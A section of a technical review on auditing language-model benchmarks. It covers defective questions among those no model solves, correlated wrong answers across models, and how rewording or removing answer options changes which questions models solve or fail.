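| Audit | Questions checked | Who or what judged them | Defective or doubtful | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Small to Large* | 107 failed by 12 models | language models | 65 (61%) | 42 |
| Lin and colleagues | 188 failed by 17 models | finance-trained curator | 141 (75%) | 47 |
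| Yuan and colleagues | 695 failed by 12 models | language models and human experts | about 193 (28%) | about 502 |
| Lue Chee Lip and colleagues | 125 with no honest pass | fixed criteria applied to test records | 26 (21%) | 78, plus 21 undecided |
| Ansari and colleagues | 250 failed by one model | physics PhD students | 238 (95%) | 12 |

A large share of the questions in several never-solved sets therefore appear to be hard rather than broken. The Terminal-Bench results don't fit Anthropic's rule of thumb that a broken task is the most likely cause when a leading model fails every trial. The audit found a fault in about a fifth of the tasks, and the share would be only 38% even if all the undecided ones were broken.

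Even the physics study, which attributed failures to the model least often, found some that seem to be real. After physicists corrected or removed the faulty questions they found in six benchmarks, 45 questions remained on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. On one, the model correctly worked out three numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals when it was supposed to add the numbers themselves. On another, it used a wavelength it had been told to exclude, again in all four attempts. In both cases, the model did most of the physics correctly but then didn't follow the question's instructions.

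A question can pass an audit and still not measure the intended skill. In the finance benchmark, option A was the correct answer to 45% of the never-solved questions but 30% of all questions, while the models chose B most often. Lin and colleagues think a preference for certain positions may have contributed to the failures. If so, reordering the options might allow models to solve some of the 47 questions with complete information.

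### Why the rates do not apply to whole benchmarks

A benchmark with few defective questions can still have a high defect rate among its never-solved questions. For example, if a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of them defective, and every model fails 25 of the defective questions and 15 of the sound ones, then 25 of the 40 never-solved questions, or 63%, are defective, compared with 3% of the whole benchmark. If a stronger model then solves ten of the 15 sound questions, the defective share of the never-solved set rises to 83%. The defect rate among never-solved questions therefore depends on both the benchmark and the models tested, so a rate found for one combination can't be applied to another.

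The audits found that harder questions were more often doubtful or incomplete. In the medical study, 61% of the questions that no model solved were doubtful, compared with 13% of those that only some of the best models solved and none in the sample that every model solved. Lin and colleagues checked 30 finance questions at each of three levels of difficulty and found missing information in one easy question, five medium ones and 17 hard ones. About a quarter of the questions in the whole finance benchmark lack information, compared with three quarters of those that no model solved.

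Some benchmarks have high defect rates throughout, not only among the questions models fail. Ansari and colleagues had specialists review questions from two collections of advanced physics problems, whether or not the model had solved them. The specialists found defects in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials, and in 21 of the 56 they reviewed from CritPt, a set of research-level problems.

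Reviewing only the questions a model failed can also inflate its corrected score. GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy on HLE-Physics rose from 47% to 79% after the audit, but the 79% excludes 86 faulty questions that the model had failed in the audit runs. Faulty questions that it had passed stayed in, because nobody reviewed them. Of the 116 questions that remained, the model had already solved 104 at least once in those runs. The rise on CMT-Benchmark, from 61% to 87%, is better evidence that faulty questions had caused the benchmark to understate the model's ability, because specialists checked all 50 questions and repaired 29 of the 30 defective ones instead of removing them.

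### Defects that an audit of failures misses

Models are often marked correct on defective questions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 36 of the 50 original CMT-Benchmark questions (72%) at least once in four attempts. Only 20 of the 50 were sound, so at least 16 of the questions it solved were defective. Checking only the 14 questions it never solved would have missed more than half of the 30 defective ones.

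In the larger benchmarks, too, most of the known defective questions fall outside the never-solved set. Of the 2,573 finance questions that lack necessary information, all but 141 were answered correctly by at least one model. Of the 1,569 image questions that Yuan and colleagues confirmed as defective, at most about 193 were among the 695 that every model failed. A single lucky guess by any model removes a defective question from the never-solved set, so larger panels and more runs hide more of these defects.

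A model may match a wrong key by luck, because it makes the same mistake as the question's author, or because it was trained on the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. It flags questions on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the key. GPT-5.4, drawing on the judgements of several strong models, classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others.

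Six of the 114 were reward models, which developers train to score other models' replies. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the apparently wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen the benchmark data in training or its developers may have tuned it too closely to those benchmarks, but they can't tell which from its answers. Including such a model in a panel would remove many questions with wrong keys from the never-solved set and make the model look better than the rest.

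This method depends on models giving different answers, so it can't find a wrong answer key that every model matches. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 questions on which all the ordinary language models agreed. The only direct check of an always-solved set in these studies is the sample of 60 medical questions, in which the auditor found nothing wrong. A clean sample of that size is compatible with a defect rate of up to about 5%, or around 70 of the 1,448 questions. The rate could be higher if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the other models.

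### How to check a never-solved question

Together, these studies support a procedure with five steps, although none of them applied all five to a never-solved set.

1. Check the key. A reviewer looks up or recalculates the answer and considers whether any other answer is equally defensible. Asking a second reviewer to defend the key, as in the medical study, guards against hasty objections.
2. Check the context. The question should include every table, figure and assumption that the answer depends on. One CritPt problem asks for the energy of a magnetic system without fully defining how to measure spin, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.
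3. Check the grader. The reviewer compares the models' actual replies with the key by hand, looking for correct answers in a different form.
4. Check the environment. For agent tasks, the author's solution should pass repeatedly and an empty solution should fail. Logs should show whether the agents could reach the files and tools they needed, and whether their runs ended in a crash or a wrong answer.
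5. Have someone solve the question independently. This person needs the right expertise and should work only from what the models received, without seeing the key or their answers.

The last step, solving the question independently, can reveal problems that a reader who already knows the expected answer might overlook. The specialists who reviewed CritPt and CMT-Benchmark were told to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. For CritPt, they had to derive the answers themselves because the official solutions weren't available. If an independent solver reaches the answer in the key, the question is probably sound and the models' failure is probably real. If the solver reaches a different answer, reviewers should compare the two derivations. If the solver can't reach an answer, the question should remain undecided.

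A second solver is worth adding when the result matters, because the physics students disagreed on 29% of the cases that two of them reviewed. Reviewers should also get some questions that the models solved, without being told which ones. This shows how often reviewers object to ordinary questions, and they may find wrong answer keys that the models matched.

One round of checking may not catch everything. Ansari and colleagues note that after benchmark developers began using experts to curate questions, as they did for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, audits by OpenAI still found more defects in software-engineering benchmarks.

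## Whether models that all fail give the same wrong answer

A score of 0 shows that a model failed, but not what it answered. Suppose a dozen models all fail a question about how long a 240-litre tank takes to drain at 15 litres a minute. If they give a dozen different numbers, they probably lack the skill and are guessing. If they all answer 3,600 minutes, they multiplied when they should have divided. If they all answer 16 minutes and the answer key lists 15, the key is wrong.

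Evaluators often store the models' answers along with the marks, so this evidence is easy to collect. But in subjects less clear-cut than arithmetic, a shared mistake can be hard to tell from an error in the answer key, because in both cases the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Models often agreed in this way on the never-solved medical and finance questions. To interpret this agreement, we need to know how often failing models would agree by chance.

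### The 160 questions that 37 models failed

Two models that guess the answer to an open-ended question will almost never give the same wrong number. On a four-option question, two models that pick at random among the three wrong options will match a third of the time. If twelve models fail such a question, at least four must give the same wrong answer.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) used published answers from 37 models to compare their wrong answers with what chance would produce. The answers came from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models failed the same 160 questions, each with ten options. For each question, Bradley calculated the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer.

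An even split would put 11% of the models on each of the nine wrong options, but by luck one option always gets more than that. With *M* wrong options and *N* models, Bradley estimates the top share as

1/*M* + √(2 ln *M* / (*N* × *M*))

which gives 22.6%. This is an approximation meant for larger panels. For 37 models choosing at random, the exact average is about seven models, or 20%.

The share of models giving the same wrong answer to a question was spread roughly evenly from 22.6% to 100%. On a typical question, therefore, about 23 of the 37 models agreed on a wrong answer, three times as many as expected by chance. On other questions, the wrong answers were almost as scattered as random guesses.

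Looking only at questions that all 37 models failed explains part of this agreement, because they are all more likely to fail a question that has a tempting wrong option. But Bradley also compared the models in pairs, using every question that both had failed, and all 666 pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than expected from random choice.

In the seven most extreme cases, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Six of these questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers the seven exceptional and writes that the key is usually right, but describes no check of the other 153 questions.

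A model can also consistently choose a wrong option for reasons unrelated to the subject. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without the passages they referred to, repeating each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the question too and asked the model to pick from the list of answers, it still chose some options much more often than others, though not always the same ones as before.

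### Agreement across hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models. For each pair, they counted how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used only these questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being correct.

The largest dataset has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of these questions have ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected if they chose at random among the wrong options. The second dataset comes from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and has answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they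 gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement varied with each characteristic of a pair, holding the others constant. In the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and sharing an architecture added 7.6 points. In the HELM data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while coming from the same company added only 2 points.

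Company names can be a poor guide to whether models are independent. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both failed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

More accurate models may agree more because they have learned the same falsehoods, but wrong answer keys could produce the same pattern. Suppose the models have learned no falsehoods in common, but 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and every model gives the true answer to those 30. Two weak models both fail another 300 questions and give the same wrong answer to 100 of them by chance, so they agree on 130 of the 330 questions they both fail, or 39%. Two strong models both fail only 30 other questions and give the same wrong answer to 10 by chance, so they agree on 40 of 60, or 67%.

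Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect. A strong model may rule out the implausible options and then choose the tempting wrong one, while a weak model picks among all the options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats every wrong option as equally attractive.

### Telling the causes apart

Models can give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same text, because their designs or training methods are similar, or because something in the test leads them all to the same option. These causes should produce different patterns.

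| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Models of different designs repeat the same false fact | Train models of one design on different texts |
| Shared design or training method | Models agree more within a family than across families | Compare pairs that have similar accuracy and training data |
| Wrong key | Strong models agree whatever their origin | Have experts solve the question without seeing the key |
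| Tempting option | Agreement falls when that option is gone | Replace the option, or ask for a free answer |
| Preference for a position, such as option B | Models agree on the letter and not on its content | Reorder the options |

The regression by Kim and colleagues can't separate the effect of shared architecture from that of shared training data. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are versions that individuals adapted from a larger developer's model, so two models with the same architecture often share training data as well.

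A preference for certain answer letters explains little of the models' agreement on wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. To estimate chance agreement, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any preference for particular letters. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) used a similar shuffle for three models that answered 1,500 questions about images. In both studies, agreement was much higher in the original answers than in the shuffled ones.

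| Study | Models | Same wrong answer when two models fail | Expected by chance | Basis of the chance figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | random choice among wrong options |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% | random choice among wrong options |
| Ding | 4 | 50–71% | 27–38% | shuffled wrong answers |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | 3 | 64–74% | 26–27% | shuffled answers |

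Ding's figures are based on only 12 to 15 shared errors per pair, and the difference for the largest Claude model could be due to chance.

None of these chance figures accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the other 36 models to estimate chance agreement for each pair, so the estimate is higher when a question's wrong answers attract models in general. They also measured how similarly two models write by giving both the same 100 unrelated prompts and checking how well their replies compressed together.

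Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models that wrote alike shared more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about 0.2. Errors in the answer key that affect every model equally can't explain why some pairs agree more than others, so part of the agreement seems to come from the models themselves. The result doesn't show whether data, design or training made the models alike.

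Using models from different families doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, this share was slightly higher across families.

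The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept a fifth of false claims, they will both accept 9.8% of false claims when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. With no correlation, they would both accept 4%.

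### Shared weak points and shared wrong beliefs

Several models can fail the same question without having learned the same wrong answer. If they have learned the same one, each model should give it in run after run. Otherwise, their answers may change between runs.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 American appeal cases in which the judges had split over the outcome. They had a language model summarise the facts and both sides' arguments, then asked three models 20 times per case, at temperature zero, which party should win. Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 53 of the cases, GPT-4o on 215 and Gemini 1.5 on 252.

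If instability were independent across models, about 11.5 of the 500 questions would have been unstable for all three (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504). The actual number was 24, about twice as many but still small. The correlations between the models' stability were only 0.12 to 0.18, so knowing that a question was unstable for one model barely helps predict whether it was unstable for another.

The models wavered on largely different questions, but they tended to favour the same side. Any two of them gave the same answer 70–79% of the time, although each agreed with the court only 46–54% of the time. With accuracies so close to 50%, independent models would have agreed with each other about half the time.

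This agreement is weak evidence that the models share false beliefs about the law. There were only two possible answers, so two models that were both wrong had to agree. At least one judge had also supported each "wrong" answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have agreed because the summaries favoured one side, which would be a flaw in the test, or because the models had similar training. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments.

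Some wrong answers in Ding's data were much more stable. Students wrote their own prompts and ran GPT-4.1 on each of their assigned GPQA questions 50 times. On 28% of the questions, the model was consistently wrong for every student who tested that question, usually two or three people.

A model can give a stable wrong answer without holding a coherent belief. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims with their opposites, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, they also both accepted its true opposite 30–78% of the time, even after adjustment for the models' general tendency to say yes. In those cases, the models share a weakness in judging the claim rather than a consistent false view of the facts.

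### What a common wrong answer says about the key

Land and Bikel look for answer keys that stronger models tend to reject. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled, excluding matters of opinion. But the method also flagged six questions from GPQA, which accepts a question only if two independent experts answer it correctly.

On these six questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. For example, one question asks which of four molecules has a particular symmetry, and the models favoured a simpler molecule than the one in the key. Land and Bikel conclude that the models' answers alone can't distinguish a shared mistake from a wrong key. They assumed that the GPQA keys were right, so some of the six keys may be wrong.

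Models' errors are correlated, so agreement among many models is weaker evidence that an answer key is wrong than it would be if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much independent information as two.

When answers are open-ended, guessing can't explain agreement, but several other things can. On six problems in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a different format, and the other four came from a shared convention or rule of thumb. On one chemistry problem, all four models correctly gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity, also correctly, as 11.44 kilojoules per gram.

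Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found equally varied causes in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. All 15 models failed the same five of 305 multiple-choice questions. On two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a concrete answer instead. One question depended on a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. Across all the questions that models failed, the models that were wrong chose the same option 87% of the time on average, but Manrique and colleagues don't report how often this would happen by chance.

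A shared wrong answer is also less likely to reveal an error in the answer key when few such errors remain. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked *PHYSICS*, a benchmark of open-ended physics problems that they later revised, for answers on which two Qwen models agreed with each other but not with the key. After AI agents re-derived the suspicious answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only five keys. An earlier audit had already corrected answers in 245 problems, so few errors that this check could find may have remained.

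When all models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is less likely to be wrong if an earlier audit has already corrected some of the errors. Suppose all models agree on a wrong answer to 20 questions with correct keys and on the right answer to ten questions with wrong keys. A third of these 30 keys are wrong. If an audit had already corrected eight of the ten, only two of the remaining 22 keys, or 9%, would be wrong.

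Checking only the answers that models agree on can also miss defects. Zhao and colleagues later reviewed the answers to problems that all five leading models got wrong, whether or not the models agreed, and removed another 75 defective problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a similar rule for statistics exams, checking every multiple-choice question that at most one model had solved. Two of these questions had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, relied on an image or referred to another question.

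Common wrong answers are therefore most useful for deciding which questions to check first. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 image questions on which every readable answer was the same wrong option, which they call only "candidates" for a wrong answer key. They published the list with each model's answer so that people could review the questions.

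## Whether shared successes and failures survive a change of wording or format

Researchers test how often a different wording would change the result by changing only a question's presentation and keeping the problem and its answer the same. Repeated runs, expert audits and comparisons of wrong answers don't test this because they leave the wording unchanged.

### Solved under every wording, some or none

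Faghih and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote every question several times, for example by reordering its clauses or making it more formal. Software discarded rewrites that were almost word-for-word copies, and other language models checked that the rest still asked the same thing. The researchers kept only questions with at least five valid wordings, which left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, typically with 7 to 10 wordings each.

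Every model answered each wording once, at temperature zero. The table gives the median share, across models, of questions that a model solved in every wording (reliable), in only some (brittle) and in none (absent). Because these are medians, the three shares don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy on original wording | Reliable | Brittle | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
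| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 618 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.0% | 93.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 471 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 902 | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 106 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 634 | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 600 | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

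Wording hardly mattered on SimpleQA, but only because the models rarely knew the answers. On more than half the TruthfulQA questions, whether the median model answered correctly depended on the wording.

Testing a single wording of GSM8K questions can give misleading results. Of the questions it failed in their original wording, the median model solved 64% under at least one other wording and 28% under most wordings. Of the questions it originally solved, it failed 18% under at least one other wording. Failures were therefore much less stable than successes, but there were far fewer of them. A model with the median accuracy would have about 56 failures and 846 successes, so at these rates roughly 36 of its failures and 152 of its successes would depend on wording.

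Most of the models were small or already old, and they answered without extended reasoning. Current leading models would probably do better, because reliability rose with size. When Faghih and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in the same family, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.0% to 94.6%, and the reliable share rose twice as much, from 67.7% to 81.0%.

Switching on extended reasoning in six Qwen3 models raised their average reliable share on GSM8K from 70.5% to 78.3%, but lowered it on MMLU from 51.6% to 40.6%. With reasoning on, the models solved slightly more MMLU questions under at least one wording, but were less consistent across wordings.

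### Equal averages, different stability

Suppose two models, E and F, each answer ten questions in five wordings.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved in all five wordings | 6 | 3 |
| Questions solved in three of the five | 0 | 5 |
| Questions solved in none | 4 | 2 |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of at least one success with two different wordings | 60% | 75% |
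| Chance that both succeed | 60% | 45% |

The last two rows are pass@2 and pass^2, calculated with different wordings in place of repeated runs.

Someone who tests only the original wordings could easily miss the difference. Model F would solve its three stable questions and perhaps three of the five unstable ones, and so score 60%, the same as model E. But half of its six successes and half of its four failures would depend on the wording.

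Faghih and colleagues found real pairs like this. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical average success rates across wordings on MMLU. With five wordings per question, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 percentage points more likely to succeed on all five and 9.3 points less likely to succeed on at least one. These two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of the 118 pairs whose averages were within two points of each other. Most of the reversals were small, though, and only eight pairs clearly differed by more than two points in each direction.

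### Rewording compared with running again

Some results that seem to depend on wording could be ordinary variation between runs. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with identical settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of individual results changed, depending on the model. Because each question has several wordings, these changes altered the measured success rate on 5.5% to 11.6% of questions. The 19.7% in the table must therefore include some questions whose results vary for reasons other than wording.

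To separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs, researchers gave four models 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, for example, two runs of Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

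Results varied more across different wordings than across repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA. It answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so its results had little room to vary.

In five attempts at a question, using five wordings instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Counts based on repeated runs of one wording therefore overstate how often models would always succeed or always fail for people who phrase the question in their own way.

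Three models failed 20 Leipzig questions in all 60 runs, and every run used the mathematicians' own wording. The upper limit of about 5% on the models' average success rate for these questions therefore applies only to that wording. The rate might be higher if the questions were reworded without changing their meaning.

### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks by adding typos, splitting words, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the text, adding a persona or an emotional remark, and paraphrasing. Eight models answered each original and altered question once.

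They then split the variance in each model's marks into two parts. If a model solves a question in a proportion *p* of its versions, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails and largest when it succeeds half the time. The average of this variance over all questions is the part associated with presentation. The other part is the variance of *p* across questions, which reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model.

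Models E and F in the invented example each have a total variance of 0.24. All of model E's variance comes from differences between questions, while half of model F's comes from differences between wordings of the same question.

Presentation accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of presentation from random variation between runs.

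The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the type of change. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, for four of the models under the most harmful change of each type.

| Model | Typos, spacing errors or missing words | Characters added around the question | Added persona, emotional remark or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
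| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Much of the measured brittleness therefore comes from damaged text. The standard setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, which would slow a human reader down too. But a few extra quotation marks caused a 21.6-point loss, which is harder to excuse.

Paraphrasing had little effect on any model's average accuracy except GPT-5's. This is consistent with the accessibility results, because a model can lose some questions and gain others when the wording changes. For the models that Faghih and colleagues tested, average accuracy across all wordings was also close to accuracy on the original wordings, even though many individual results changed.

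A model can fail a question in a way that shows it still has the underlying skill. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Romanou and colleagues found that models copied split words from the question into their code, so some programs had the right logic but wouldn't run. If every model failed a question this way, it would count as never solved even though they could all write the program.

Reasoning step by step made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to changes in wording or format. Three of the most harmful changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points without such reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

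### Taking away the answer options

Changing a question's format can have a larger effect than changing its wording. In *From Small to Large*, twelve models answered 2,576 medical exam questions, first with four options and then with none. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, about twice the drop that Chen found on graduate-level science questions. Every model lost at least 23 percentage points, and the two with specialised medical training lost the most.

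Lucky guesses can explain only part of this. A model that knew the answers to 50.9% of the questions and guessed at random among four options on the rest would score about 63%. The other 19 or so points must have come from something else, such as recognising the right answer on sight or ruling out implausible options.

Some questions are also unsuitable without their answer options. One asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the key is "CRISPR". A model that named a different gene-editing tool would be right but get no credit. Another asks for the true statement about a particular tooth, which nobody can identify without the statements. Both come from MedMCQA, the benchmark with the largest drop, from 76.3% to 40.7%. A veterinarian who reviewed a sample of 25 rejected answers agreed with all the rejections, but the judge's task was only to compare each answer with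 the key.

To test whether the models had seen the questions before, the study also showed them only the answer options and asked them to write the matching question. The judge accepted between 9.3% and 26.8% of each model's attempts as matching the original. On average, models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they had reconstructed than on the others. The gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options.

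This could mean that the models remembered those questions, or that the questions were easy and had options that gave away the topic. Further checks favoured the second explanation:

- Two AI raters examined 120 accepted reconstructions. Both judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary medical knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.
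- When the analysis compared different models on the same question, those that had reconstructed it were no longer clearly more likely to answer it correctly.
- Given the first half of a question, models were no better at completing it when the prompt named the benchmark it came from. Nearly word-for-word completions were rare either way, with 10 in 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the benchmark and 4 in 2,160 when it didn't.

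Memorised text therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the successes. But training on a question could still help a model answer it, even if the model can't reproduce the text, and only the companies can inspect the training data of closed models. For multiple-choice questions that every model solves, the results raise a more immediate doubt about whether the models could produce the answer without being shown the options.

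### Errors on supposedly solved benchmarks

When leading models score about 95% on a benchmark, researchers often treat it as solved and blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked that assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, then corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions so that a perfect score would be possible.

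Removing 26 faulty questions from a sample of 300 GSM8K questions and correcting the answer key for one other cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so faulty questions explained only about half of the errors. Each of the 24 models still failed at least one of the remaining 274 questions. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, faulty questions explained 77% of the errors.

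Some of the remaining failures were systematic. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Vendrow and colleagues didn't inspect questions on which every model matched the answer key, so their cleaning method would miss any errors in those questions.

Those models date from January 2025 or earlier. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows how small the remaining failure rates can be. It tests models on a very large number of questions generated from templates for school mathematics problems. On one template, three small models had failure rates from about one in 3,900 to one in 1,600. All three would usually get perfect scores on a benchmark with a few hundred such questions, although one fails more than twice as often as another.

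*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models repeatedly on variations of the same questions. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right in 96–98% of single attempts, and each could solve every group at least once. But the chance that a model would succeed in all 16 attempts at a group, four for each prompt, averaged only 85.8%.

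That is still much better than if failures were spread evenly. A model with a 97% chance of success on every attempt would succeed on all 16 attempts only 61% of the time. The failures must therefore be concentrated in a minority of the groups. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual tasks.

These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the prompts in a group can have different answers, for instance when the picture contains a different number of mugs. Kelly and colleagues also kept a prompt only if at least one of several leading models had failed it, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary easy questions. Individual volunteers or staff who attempted the original prompt in each group were right 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested whether they could succeed 16 times in a row.

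### Whether a reworded question is equally hard

One objection to these experiments is that rewriting a question may change its difficulty, or even its answer. If it does, failing the new version would not show that the model is brittle.

Faghih and colleagues had people compare 1,072 pairs of wordings, and their judgements matched the automatic checks in 97–98% of cases. The remaining 2–3% of disagreements still matter, because a single faulty rewording is enough to make a question look brittle. If 2.3% of the GSM8K rewordings were faulty, and each question had six of them, about 13% of the questions would have at least one faulty rewording.

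Faulty rewordings probably explain less than half of the median model's losses from rewording. When the GSM8K questions were reworded, the median model failed 18% of those it had originally solved, but the most stable model failed only 8%. If a rewording had changed the correct answer, the most stable model should usually have failed too.

The rewordings also weren't much harder on average. In the comparisons between model sizes, the larger models scored 94.6% on the original GSM8K questions and 92.6% across all wordings. On MMLU, they scored 75.3% on the original questions and 75.9% across all wordings. Individual rewordings could still be harder or easier than the original, even when they meant the same thing.

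Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether their changes removed information needed to answer the question. In a sample of 2,400 questions with the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, it flagged only five. But a question can keep all its information and still become harder to read. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that paraphrases written by a language model could be easier for other models because their wording is more standard. If so, tests that use such paraphrases would understate how much models struggle with the way people actually write.

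Writing good variants is difficult even for simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups after an audit because the original prompt or several variants were ambiguous, had a wrong answer, confused the grader or changed the task.

The most direct check would be to have people solve both versions and compare their accuracy and speed on each. In the studies by Faghih and colleagues and by Romanou and colleagues, people judged whether versions were equivalent but did not solve them. Kelly and colleagues had people solve only the original prompts.

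### From single models to a panel

These studies classify questions separately for each model, so their main results don't show how many of the questions that a panel of models always or never solves would stay in those sets after rewording. Suppose models E and F solved the same six questions in their original wording and failed the same four. Across all five wordings, their always-solved set would shrink from six questions to three and their never-solved set from four to two, because of model F's instability alone.

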